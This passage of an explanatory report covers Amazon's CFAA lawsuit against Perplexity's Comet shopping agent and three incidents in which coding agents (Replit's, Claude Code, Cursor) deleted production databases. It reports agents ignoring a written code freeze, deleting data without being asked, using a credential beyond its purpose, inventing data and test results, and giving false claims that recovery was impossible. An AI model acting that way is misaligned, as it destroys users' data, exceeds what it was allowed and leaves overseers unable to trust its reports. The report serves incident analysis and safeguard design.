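Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge can make before trial. To get one before proving its case, Amazon had to show that it would probably win, that it would probably suffer harm that money couldn't later repair, and that fairness and the public interest favoured an order.

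Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction on March 9, 2026, after indicating at a hearing that it was a close call. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". The distinction comes from *Facebook v Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court whose rulings bind judges in California. Power Ventures ran a website that brought together people's contacts from several social networks. With its users' permission, it had promotional messages sent to their friends through Facebook, and it carried on after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit held that Power could reasonably have relied on its users' consent at first, but not after Facebook's demand.

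On this reasoning, Amazon had a strong case because it had warned Perplexity before and after Comet's release. Kieran McCarthy, in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, objects that Chesney never asked whether an agent should count as a browser or as a human assistant using borrowed login details. McCarthy also thinks the comparison with Power is poor, because a Comet user is just shopping, whereas Power was using Facebook users' data to build a rival service and marketing itself to their friends.

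Two other precedents were more favourable to Perplexity. In *hiQ v LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that a company that copies publicly available data doesn't access a computer "without authorization", but this didn't help Perplexity much because its agent worked behind a password. In *Van Buren v United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to see information don't break the CFAA by using it for an improper purpose. The Court also described the losses the CFAA covers as technological harms, which suggests damage to computers or data. Perplexity argued that Amazon had suffered no such harm.

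According to McCarthy, Chesney acknowledged the question but settled it in Amazon's favour without explaining why. Chesney accepted as a loss the time Amazon's employees had spent building tools to block Comet and detect it in future, which came to well over $5,000. Other judges have accepted similar costs. This kind of loss is still odd, because a company could create it by paying staff to block any program it disliked. Chesney also found harm that money couldn't repair, because Perplexity would otherwise continue.

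The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to delete the customer data its agent had collected there. Chesney delayed the order for a week, and Perplexity appealed the next day. Before the order took effect, the Ninth Circuit put it on hold for the whole appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

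### Why Amazon lost in August

On August 4, 2026, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. The panel focused on the word "access" in the CFAA. A court must establish who accessed a computer before it can ask whether the access was authorised, and the judges thought the user had accessed it.

They reached that conclusion in steps:

1. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is neither, so it can't be the one that accesses Amazon.
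2. Under *Van Buren*, to access a computer means to enter it. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, so Perplexity doesn't enter by that route.
3. Perplexity might still enter by using the Assistant as its tool. But the user's browser makes the requests, at the user's direction, and receiving screenshots and sending back instructions isn't enough to make the entry Perplexity's.

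The judges could do this without overturning *Power Ventures*, because the earlier judges had simply assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers.

They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and its words have the same meaning in a civil suit. If Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, its users might be guilty of helping. Smith thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with Comet.

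The third step is the least convincing. The Assistant is a tool, but the user and Perplexity both direct it. The user asks for a toaster, and Perplexity's servers determine how to get through Amazon's pages to buy one. Smith says little about why the user's contribution counts and Perplexity's doesn't. Eric Goldman, whose comments appear with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), recalls a 2007 case about software that ticket brokers used to buy up scarce seats. As Goldman reads the case, the brokers operated the software, and its maker, RMG, helped by relaying their requests. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. A software company can evidently do enough for its users to become responsible itself, but it isn't clear how much is enough.

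For now, whether a buying agent needs a website's permission depends heavily on where its software runs. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their agents use. If Perplexity moved Comet's browser onto its own servers, it might well lose, even if the agent made the same purchase from the same account. "Buy with Pro", which ordered through Perplexity's own accounts, would also have been harder to defend. This distinction makes more sense as a reading of a 1984 law against hacking than as a policy on shopping agents, since the risks to Amazon and the customer hardly change with where the software runs. Smith expressly declined to set up "a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

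The judges were also unimpressed by Amazon's evidence of harm. Its witnesses said that the agent "may not select the best price", which is a prediction, not a record of anyone overpaying. Smith considered a worse shopping experience a rather abstract harm, and thought it equally unclear how far users would blame the Assistant for it, since they had chosen to use it. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon's. According to Perplexity, the expert hadn't been able to reproduce the risks fully, and the company had since addressed them.

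### Does Amazon still have a say?

The August ruling left open whether a customer's permission is enough. The judges found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so, as ZwillGen points out, they didn't need to decide whether it was authorised to, or whether Amazon's costs counted as a loss. *Power Ventures* still applies to a company that does access another company's computers, so a user's consent may not protect an agent built differently from Perplexity's. The judges also didn't rule on the argument of the News/Media Alliance (2026) that a bot lacks authorisation if it misidentifies itself to get around a website's restrictions.

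Amazon can still set conditions for its customers, as Smith noted in a footnote. A customer who uses Comet may be breaking Amazon's terms, and Goldman wonders whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. It seems unlikely to sue people over small purchases, but it could close their accounts. Contract terms can matter more than the CFAA. hiQ won its CFAA argument against LinkedIn, but it had also broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity could also face other claims, such as trespass to chattels (interfering with another's property, here Amazon's servers).

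Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on August 18 to reconsider, calling Comet's agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported, and the dispute returned to the district court. By September 21, Amazon was accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. This could matter a lot if it concerns how the servers communicate with Amazon, because the judges left open how they would rule on different facts. Amazon had also blocked Muse, an AI product from Meta, from its store, which a shop can do without winning a lawsuit if it can recognise the agent.

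### Purchases the user didn't want

A user who lets an agent into an Amazon account hasn't necessarily agreed to everything it buys. If the agent pays $90 for a toaster that another seller on the site offers for $60, the user has authorised this kind of purchase but is $30 worse off. The user can probably return the toaster, but that takes time, and the user may not notice the agent's mistake. Whether the sale binds the user is the same problem as in Quoine v B2C2, and any right to a refund depends on the payment rules covered in a later section.

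The lawsuit provides almost no evidence on how often buying agents make mistakes. When Amazon sued, SiliconANGLE (2025) mentioned early customer reviews suggesting that Comet's agent didn't always buy what people wanted. These reviews are a reason to look further, but they don't establish how much anyone lost or whether they got it back. The appeal court's opinion doesn't mention any customer who received the wrong goods or paid too much.

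If Amazon could see which orders came from agents, it would be well placed to find such customers, because it could compare the prices and return rates of those orders with those of orders placed by people. As long as an agent looks like a person using Chrome, Amazon can't tell whether the agent or the customer made a bad purchase.

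## Replit and DataTalks.Club, 2025–2026: two production databases deleted

People disagree about who was to blame for these two deletions, but not about whether an agent carried them out. In July 2025, the coding agent of Replit, a Californian company that lets customers build software in a web browser, deleted Jason Lemkin's live database after he had told it to make no more changes. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code deleted the platform where DataTalks.Club, Alexey Grigorev's online course provider, kept two and a half years of student work, including its live database. Grigorev saw the command beforehand and let it run. Both men got their data back.

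### Lemkin's code freeze

Lemkin is a technology investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people building software businesses. In July 2025 he tried "vibe coding", in which the user describes a program in ordinary language and an agent writes it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Replit advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" and promoted the story of a manager with no coding skills who had built software that saved money. Lemkin called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. In three and a half days he spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan.

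His app for SaaStr's members held records on executives and companies. Replit's agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*. Replit was both the agent vendor and the infrastructure provider, and Anthropic was only the model developer.

After about a week, Lemkin began complaining on X that the agent was hiding bugs behind invented data and false test results. He later described a database of 4,000 fictional people. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* presents the invented data as an attempt to cover up the deletion, but Lemkin began complaining about invented data before the deletion.

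Lemkin declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the code, often just before a release. A company can enforce a freeze by setting its systems to reject changes, but Lemkin had no such setting and relied on written instructions. According to Tianzhou's *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* (2026), one of them, in a project file called replit.md, said "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* counts eleven warnings in capital letters, though in The Register's report Lemkin seems to connect the eleven warnings with the fictional people. The model received the instructions as text with the rest of its input, and no other part of the system blocked commands that broke them.

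The agent then ran "npm run db:push". A command with this name usually changes a database's structure to match the program's code, and it can delete tables that the code doesn't describe, along with all their records. In the screenshots Lemkin posted on July 18, the agent reported deleting records for 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Most news reports repeated the agent's figures, and SaaStr has since used them in its own account.

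On July 20, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database. In a post reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), he said this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". Lemkin didn't publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, as The Stack points out, so outsiders can't check everything he described. Masad's confirmation is the best evidence in the case because Replit had the records and a strong reason to dispute Lemkin's account.

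### Why an agent at work on a draft could reach live data

Replit gave each app a single database for both test and production data, as it acknowledged in a later announcement excerpted by PulseAugur. Any command the agent ran while building Lemkin's app therefore ran on his live data too.

SaaStr accepts some of the blame because its team had never considered that the two databases might be the same one. Lemkin had also been around software long enough to know to ask. He wrote that his chief technology officer's first rule had been never to touch the production database. But the makers of a product for people who can't code can't rely on those users to ask whether its databases are separate.

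An earlier Replit post on safe vibe coding had already listed separate development and production databases among the features the company was introducing, according to a summary by Plushcap, a site that tracks company blogs. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025) dates the feature's launch, as a test version for new apps, to July 21, three days after Lemkin reported the deletion.

### The rollback that was supposed to be impossible

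Lemkin asked the agent whether he could get the data back. It replied that it had destroyed every earlier version and that Replit's rollback function didn't cover databases. He tried the function anyway and reported the same day that it had worked.

The agent's answer contradicted Replit's documentation. The quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, explained that a rollback also reverses database changes. Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks* lists the database's contents among the things saved in each checkpoint, a copy of a project at a given moment. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes Masad as saying the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". If so, the model was probably guessing. Its answer fits a confident guess as well as it fits lying, which is what Lemkin called it.

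The guess could have done more lasting damage than the deletion. SaaStr says the guess nearly prevented the recovery, because a user who believed it might have started over or waited until the checkpoint was no longer available. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the answer if he had known then how often AI systems give false ones.

Because the rollback worked, the actual harm was small. Lemkin lost time and some trust in the product, and SaaStr briefly lost the use of its records. The Stack doubted that "production" was the right word for an app he had built so quickly. The OECD's entry, which an AI system wrote, still refers to "permanent data loss". NDTV reported that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and a post-mortem.

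### What Replit changed

Besides launching separate databases, Replit gave the agent access to its documentation on August 1 and redesigned the database screen to make the two databases easier to tell apart, as Palmer (2025) announced. It also introduced Plan Mode, which lets users discuss changes with the agent without the agent making any.

Plan Mode isn't a code freeze, because the agent can change code again as soon as the user switches back to the normal mode. On July 20, Lemkin had posted that nobody could enforce a spoken or written freeze in apps like Replit. By his account, the agent broke the freeze again seconds later. SaaStr still considers the lack of an enforceable freeze a problem with every vibe coding platform.

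The separate databases matter far more because they limit the damage an agent can do, like the capital limit that Knight lacked. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent can now read live data only through a copy that it can't alter. Changes to the structure of the production database take effect when the user publishes a new version of the app. Replit warns the user about any change that could remove data, offers a test on a temporary copy, and waits for approval. An agent that ignored a freeze today would damage the test records instead of live data.

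The protection covers only the production database that Replit manages, so a customer who connects an outside database and stores the password in the project may not have it. Older apps also took a long time to get it. Under Replit's previous system, an app, any copy of it, and the published versions of both all used the same database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on June 8, 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's posts.

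### Terraform and its state file

The DataTalks.Club deletion involved a more technical tool, Terraform, and a much more expert user. Terraform sets up servers, databases and networks in the cloud. The user writes files that describe what should exist, and Terraform creates it through the cloud provider. It records what it has created in a state file, which it uses on later runs to match each part of the description to a real database or server.

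Three Terraform commands were central to Grigorev's case. "Plan" compares the description with the state file and lists what Terraform would create, change or delete. "Apply" carries out those changes. "Destroy" deletes everything listed in the state file.

Suppose a company's description contains one database and two servers, all already running. With the right state file, "plan" reports no changes. If the file is missing, Terraform has no record of the three, and "apply" starts to build a second database and two more servers beside the originals. "Destroy" would then remove whatever the state file lists, which could be the new set, or the originals if somebody has put the old state file back. The command is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the command alone which set it will delete.

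### How Claude Code deleted the course platform

Grigorev teaches Terraform, and he told Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he could make changes with it if someone woke him in the night. His post-mortem and that interview give this sequence:

1. Grigorev wanted to move the website of a new project, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Claude Code advised him to keep it separate from DataTalks.Club's systems. He combined the two anyway, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
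2. At about 10 p.m. on February 26, 2026, he had Claude Code run "plan" and "apply" on a new computer. He thought he kept the state file online, but it was on his old computer, so Terraform set out to build everything from scratch.
3. He had expected five or six new items and saw about a hundred. Claude Code was already creating them, because he was running it in a mode that skips its usual requests for permission. He stopped it partway.
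4. He told it to find the duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile he copied his Terraform folder, including the real state file, from the old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison.
5. Claude Code unpacked the folder, and the real state file replaced the one that listed only the duplicates. Grigorev didn't notice.
6. The agent had trouble deleting some of the duplicates one at a time, and announced that it would run "terraform destroy" because this would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought that made sense and let it go ahead.

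By about 11 p.m. the command had deleted the database, network and servers behind the course platform. If it had run a few minutes earlier, when the other state file was in place, it would have removed only the duplicates.

Terraform normally lists what it is about to delete and waits for the user to type "yes". That list would have included the live database. Grigorev's timeline includes an "auto-approve" command, which skips this confirmation, so he seems to have agreed to the deletion without seeing the list.

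The accident resembles Lobstar Wilde's gift of its tokens. After a restart, that agent had no record of what its wallet held, and Grigorev's new computer had no record of what was running on AWS. In both cases, the agent's next steps would have been sensible if its assumptions about what was there had been correct.

### Backups that disappeared with the database

Grigorev was calm at first, because AWS made a backup, or snapshot, every night at 2 a.m. Then he found he couldn't open any of them. AWS's support staff confirmed that the request to delete the database had included an instruction to delete the snapshots. He had never tested a full recovery, and he told Rootly he hadn't known that deleting the database would also delete the backups.

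Grigorev's support plan didn't let him report a technical fault. Around midnight he bought one that did, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and an engineer replied within 40 minutes. AWS had kept a snapshot that he couldn't see, and made it available to him the next evening. The restored database had 1,943,200 rows in the table of course answers alone.

The platform was offline for about a day while students on one course were working through the final modules. Grigorev writes that he had begun planning how to rescue that course, but the loss would have been permanent for older courses. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* describes the data as lost but doesn't mention that AWS restored them.

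AWS's hidden copy saved Grigorev's data, but he had not planned for it. Lemkin was luckier because Replit's checkpoints were a standard feature that he could use himself once he ignored the agent's advice.

As he explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev then changed how he works:

- He keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, so "destroy" can't remove them.
- Every night an automatic process builds a working database from the latest backup and checks that it can read from it.
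- He turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. Somebody can still switch it off, but no longer by accident.
- He moved the state file online, so a new computer no longer starts without it.
- Claude Code can't run Terraform commands at all. Grigorev reads each plan and runs the commands himself.

Any one of the first three would have made the deletion much less serious, and none depends on the agent behaving well. The last depends on Grigorev's attention, which failed that night, and he admitted to Rootly that he is probably still overconfident about Terraform. He also moved the new project into its own Terraform set-up but kept both projects in one AWS account, because a second seemed like too much work for one person.

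### Whose fault was it?

Lemkin had forbidden changes, but Replit's agent deleted his production database anyway, so he has a real complaint about the product. Grigorev saw Claude Code propose the command that deleted his database and didn't object. He says "This incident was my fault," and on those facts he is mostly to blame.

Replit's design explains more of Lemkin's loss than the agent's disobedience does, because it gave the agent access to live records. Language models sometimes ignore instructions, and Replit, which sold a product built on them, was in the best position to plan for that. If it had already separated the test and live databases, the same command would have deleted only test data.

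Grigorev had more control over each step than Lemkin did. He switched off Anthropic's built-in permission request and overruled the agent's warning against combining the two projects. He also knew what "destroy" does, whereas Lemkin probably didn't know what "db:push" did.

Still, Grigorev is too generous to Claude Code. He told Rootly that he had instructed it not to touch production and to show him a list before deleting anything. His written post-mortem says he wanted the existing systems left alone but doesn't mention the list. If he remembers correctly, Claude Code broke an explicit instruction. It also replaced the state file and then recommended a command whose effect depended on that file. Grigorev thought he was agreeing to remove some duplicates, not the platform, and an engineer who had asked for his approval in the same way would deserve a good part of the blame.

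His approval also shows the limits of permission requests. If Claude Code had asked "May I run terraform destroy?", he would very likely have said yes, because he believed the command would delete only the duplicates. A useful request would have named the database. Grigorev concluded in the interview that an agent working on anything serious should have no way to reach production, because a capable model can often get the same result with a different command if one is blocked.

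Anthropic supplied the models behind both agents. It also made the agent used at DataTalks.Club, including the permission check and the option to turn it off, but it had no say in how many databases a Replit app had or what Replit's agent could do to them.

### What an agent's confession is worth

Much of the coverage of Lemkin's case centred on the agent's apology. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". When Lemkin asked it to rate the damage out of 100, it answered 95. An agent that deleted the data of another company, PocketOS, in April 2026 also wrote a list of the rules it had broken, according to lifeof_jer's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

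A model writes these testimony-like texts the same way it writes any other reply. It receives the conversation so far, including the command, the result and the user's angry question, and produces a plausible continuation. Unless the model wrote notes while working, that input contains no record of why it chose the command. When Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the whole database without permission during a "code and action freeze", it said yes and repeated his phrase.

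Some of the agent's confession was wrong. It claimed to have destroyed "months of work", but Lemkin had been using Replit for little more than a week. In the same series of messages, it told him he couldn't recover the data. It also accepted his description of the freeze as protection. PC Gamer's *I destroyed months of your work in seconds* quotes it telling him "you had protection in place specifically to prevent this". His lack of any such protection was a large part of the problem.

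The agent's explanation, according to Fortune, was that it panicked when its database queries came back empty. This is harder to test. The model may instead have taken the empty results to mean that the database held nothing worth keeping, so the command looked safe. If the model tends to act rashly under pressure, its developer might train it differently, whereas if it misread an empty result, Replit could have the command count the existing records before deleting any. An investigator can't determine from the confession which explanation is right, though rerunning the same situation many times might help.

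An agent's statements are more useful when someone can check them against another record. The Replit agent named the command it had run, which Replit could check in its logs. When Grigorev asked Claude Code why it was creating so many resources, it answered that Terraform was operating as if none existed, which the missing state file confirmed. It later told him that it had deleted the database, which matched AWS's records.

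An agent's confession can also draw attention away from the people who could have prevented the loss. Replit's agent blamed only itself for deleting the records and didn't mention the shared database, which Replit had designed and could fix within days. Grigorev's post-mortem contains no notable apology from Claude Code, but it explains far more because he examined the files, permissions and backups to find out how one command could delete so much.

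## PocketOS, April 2026: one deletion and four parties who could have prevented it

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicle records. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent working for the company deleted its production database and the attached backups with a single request that took nine seconds. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the cloud company Railway hosted the database. In Jason Lemkin's case, Replit had supplied both the agent and the infrastructure, but here they came from different companies. Anysphere, Anthropic, Railway or PocketOS itself could have prevented the loss. PocketOS got its data back two days later, which many reports leave out.

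### One request to Railway

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who posts on X as lifeof_jer, published a long account the day after the deletion. Railway gave its version the following Tuesday in a blog post by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Together they give this sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a mismatched credential.
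2. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database's files on Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services.
4. It sent the token to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands, with an instruction to delete the volume and the volume's ID.
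5. Railway's servers accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database.

Neither account explains how an agent working in staging picked a volume with production data on it. The agent later wrote that it had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. If they did, PocketOS's staging environment had much the same flaw as Replit's old databases.

Crane posted his account on April 25 and wrote that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon", which would be April 24. He also wrote that April 23 was the day before the deletion. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* also gives April 24. News reports disagree about the date. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, an ABC News article, calls Sunday "the day after the initial incident", which would put the deletion on April 25. The same article wrongly describes Cursor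 as Railway's product.

According to *AI agents behaving badly*, published by the English accountants' institute ICAEW, Crane was monitoring the agent but could not stop it. He doesn't mention this in his own post. Monitoring would have made little difference, because there was nothing left to interrupt once the agent had sent the request.

### A Saturday without bookings

On Saturday morning customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, so every reservation and new account since then was missing. The newest firms were no longer in the database, though Stripe was still billing them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

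Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours. The number comes from Crane's post, in which he wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were working again, with large gaps in their records, so they were probably without any system for less than 30 hours and without their recent data for about two days.

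Nobody has published how many rental firms this affected or what it cost them. The only account of their weekend is Crane's, and he wrote it while angry with his suppliers. But a rental firm that can't see its bookings on a Saturday morning has suffered a realised harm, even if all the records come back later.

### How the data came back

Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes of the deletion. Cooper replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". A day later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could restore anything. On Sunday Cooper and Crane got in touch directly, and both told Leib that Railway recovered the data within 30 minutes.

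Railway still had copies of the data. Besides the backups that customers set up, it keeps what it calls disaster backups in another location in case a data centre fails. But Abdelwahab says the agent's request had made the customer's own backups "look unavailable" on Railway's website, so Crane had no way of knowing that anything survived.

If the recovery really took half an hour, Railway could have finished it on Friday evening, before anyone came to collect a car. The agent caused the outage, but Railway's slow response accounts for most of the harm to the rental firms. Crane suspected that Railway either knew it couldn't recover the data or had no recovery procedure and was trying to invent one. Railway's blog post doesn't explain the two-day delay.

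Many accounts cover events only through Saturday and omit the later recovery of the data. Techzine reported that data from the past few months "could not be fully recovered". OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists "significant data loss" and doesn't mention the recovery. Both match what Crane believed when he posted. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces his later message, "They have recovered the data (thank God!)", and describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway says the same. Crane had good reason to object if anything was still missing, so his confirmation is good evidence that the data was recovered.

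The recovery also makes it unlikely that Crane made the story up to get attention, as some readers of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, suspected. Railway had little reason to confirm a failure of its own product that never happened.

### What the model and Cursor were supposed to prevent

Crane expected vendors to say he should have used a better model, so he stressed that he had paid for Anthropic's flagship. He had also given the agent written safety rules. According to the agent's reply afterwards, these included never guessing and not running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them (git is the tool programmers use to track versions of their code). Crane says these rules are consistent with his own files and Cursor's documentation.

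The second rule didn't literally apply, since deleting a volume on Railway isn't a git command, but a competent engineer would have understood its purpose. Claude Opus 4.6 had arguably gone wrong even before the deletion, when it took a credential from a file that nobody had pointed it to. PocketOS hadn't supplied it for this task, and the model could have stopped and asked. Of the four companies, only Anthropic could have trained the model to do so more reliably.

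Cursor's part is the hardest to judge. Crane quotes its documentation as advertising "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands that might damage production. *Empty Pockets*, an article on the programming-disaster site The Daily WTF, interprets the documentation more narrowly. In that interpretation, Cursor blocks unsafe operations by its own tools but asks the user to approve each action by an outside tool, such as Railway's MCP connection, unless the user has exempted that tool. The article assumes that PocketOS had switched such protections off.

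But the agent used curl, a command-line program for sending web requests, rather than Railway's MCP connection. The relevant setting was therefore whether Cursor had to ask before running such a command. Crane didn't give that setting in his post. Writing as jeremyccrane in the Hacker News thread *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, he said only that PocketOS had "followed all Cursor rules".

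Another commenter there recalled Crane writing on X that the agent was in Plan Mode, which is meant to limit it to reading until the user approves a plan. If that is true, Cursor's product failed to do what it promised. Crane says a Cursor employee had already acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode in December 2025, after an agent kept running commands despite being told to run nothing. If PocketOS had instead allowed the agent to run any command without asking, Cursor is much less to blame. Cursor's logs might settle this, but neither company has released them.

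### A token that could do everything

Crane criticized Railway most strongly. In his view, every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it gives its holder full control. He said Railway hadn't warned PocketOS that a token made for domain names could delete a database, and that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known.

That overstates the problem. Abdelwahab lists four ways to get access, from the broadest to the narrowest:

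- an account token, which works on everything in the customer's account;
- a workspace token, limited to one workspace, such as a team's;
- a project token, limited to one project and, if the customer chooses, to one environment within it, such as staging;
- a login through the browser, by which a user grants an outside app specific permissions.

PocketOS had an account token. Abdelwahab writes that "the right scope existed", but admits that Railway's website didn't make it obvious which scope to choose and that the easiest route produced a token with too many permissions.

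Even the narrowest suitable token might not have prevented the deletion. The Daily WTF's writer tried creating tokens on Railway and found that the narrowest kind could still do anything within its environment. PocketOS needed a token that could change domains, presumably those of its live services, so any token for that job could also have deleted the production volume. A token limited to staging would have kept the agent away from production, but PocketOS couldn't have used it to manage the live domains.

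Crane was therefore wrong that Railway offered no limits, since customers could restrict where a token worked. But he was right that they could not restrict what it did there, which was the limit he needed. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that AWS lets customers deny a credential the power to delete databases. With a restriction like that, Railway would have refused the agent's request no matter how the agent got the token.

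### Why the dashboard waited and the API didn't

When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the website for managing an account, Railway kept the data for 48 hours in case they changed their mind. It deleted the volume immediately if a program sent the same instruction through the API.

Abdelwahab explains that the API had always run whatever a valid token requested, and that customers' automated scripts relied on this. Cooper told Leib that the agent had called a "legacy endpoint", an old part of the API that lacked the delay, which sounds less deliberate. Both explanations can be true. People misclick, so Railway gave them time to undo a deletion. Someone who writes a script to remove a volume has usually thought about it first, and a script that deletes test volumes every night shouldn't have to wait for a person. An agent combines the risks of both, because it can write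 and run the script within seconds, before anyone has considered whether the deletion is a good idea.

Still, the delay didn't have to disrupt scripts. Railway could have reported the volume as deleted immediately and kept the data for two days, using some extra storage. Railway added the 48-hour delay to its API within four days of the PocketOS deletion, so the change can't have been very difficult.

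Crane wanted a stricter safeguard, with destructive commands requiring a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as a text message to the owner. The message would go to a person, which answers an objection from several people on Hacker News that an agent asked "Are you sure?" would simply answer yes. A more serious difficulty is that some companies' software creates and removes volumes all day, and nobody could approve each deletion. AWS lets owners switch on deletion protection for the databases that matter, as Alexey Grigorev did after losing his. Switching it off takes a separate request, but an agent with a powerful enough token could send that too.

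A delay helps even if nobody foresaw the mistake. PocketOS would still have gone offline, but Crane noticed the deletion within minutes and could have reversed it himself. A delay on deleting volumes wouldn't help if an agent emptied the tables inside a database, as Replit's did, because the volume itself would still be there.

### The backup PocketOS didn't have

Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared together. The Daily WTF doubted that this was literally true, and the recovery suggests the doubt was justified. But customers had to plan as if it were true, because Railway's documentation warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", a line Crane quotes and describes as buried.

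A company can protect itself against this by keeping a copy of its data somewhere else. Commenters on Hacker News cited the 3-2-1 rule, an old guideline to keep three copies of the data on two kinds of storage, with one copy in a different place. If PocketOS had copied its database to another company's servers every night, it could have restored Thursday's copy on Friday afternoon and lost less than a day of bookings. The Daily WTF notes that the three-month-old backup suggests PocketOS once made separate copies and then stopped.

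PocketOS had also left the token in a file the agent could read. Crane's defence is that he didn't know how much the token could do. That partly excuses the mistake, but even a token that could only change domains could take a customer's booking site offline, so it shouldn't have been stored there.

Crane called the incident "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". The Daily WTF replied that it was a PocketOS failure too. Many readers were harsher, and some blamed Crane alone. jeremyccrane answered that the company had thought its keys were protected and had "trusted the backups of a heavily used infrastructure company". He conceded little else, whereas Grigorev had taken nearly all the blame for his own deletion.

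The critics are right about the backup. PocketOS held other businesses' records, and only PocketOS could make sure that a copy existed beyond Railway's control. The critics are less convincing when they excuse Railway. A customer who had only ever deleted things on the dashboard would reasonably assume that deletions through the API could be undone too. Railway knew about both routes, and its fix protected every customer at once. If the API had already had the delay, PocketOS's carelessness with the token and the model's bad decision would have caused a short outage that Crane could have ended himself.

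A more cautious model would have asked before deleting the data, a working approval step in Cursor would have shown somebody the command, and a token limited to domains would have made the request fail. This makes it hard to assign shares of the fault. Each company can truthfully say that the data would have been safe if one of the others had done better, but that does not excuse any of them.

### What Railway changed

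Railway extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions and to backups, and promised to make the choice of token clearer. Cooper used the incident to promote an upcoming product called Guardrails, which lets administrators restrict what other team members can do. According to Abdelwahab, its two policies at the time covered public web addresses and public network connections, so neither would have stopped the deletion.

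Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's hosted MCP connection, which Railway was promoting the day before the incident. The user logs in through a browser and picks the projects the agent may reach, and the agent gets a fixed set of tools and a short-lived token that isn't stored on the computer. Crane thought this connection had the same weaknesses as the rest of Railway's API. As Railway describes it, the connection is considerably safer, but Abdelwahab's claim that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" with it goes too far. An agent that can also run commands and finds an old account token on the same computer can still bypass the connection and write to the API directly, as PocketOS's agent did.

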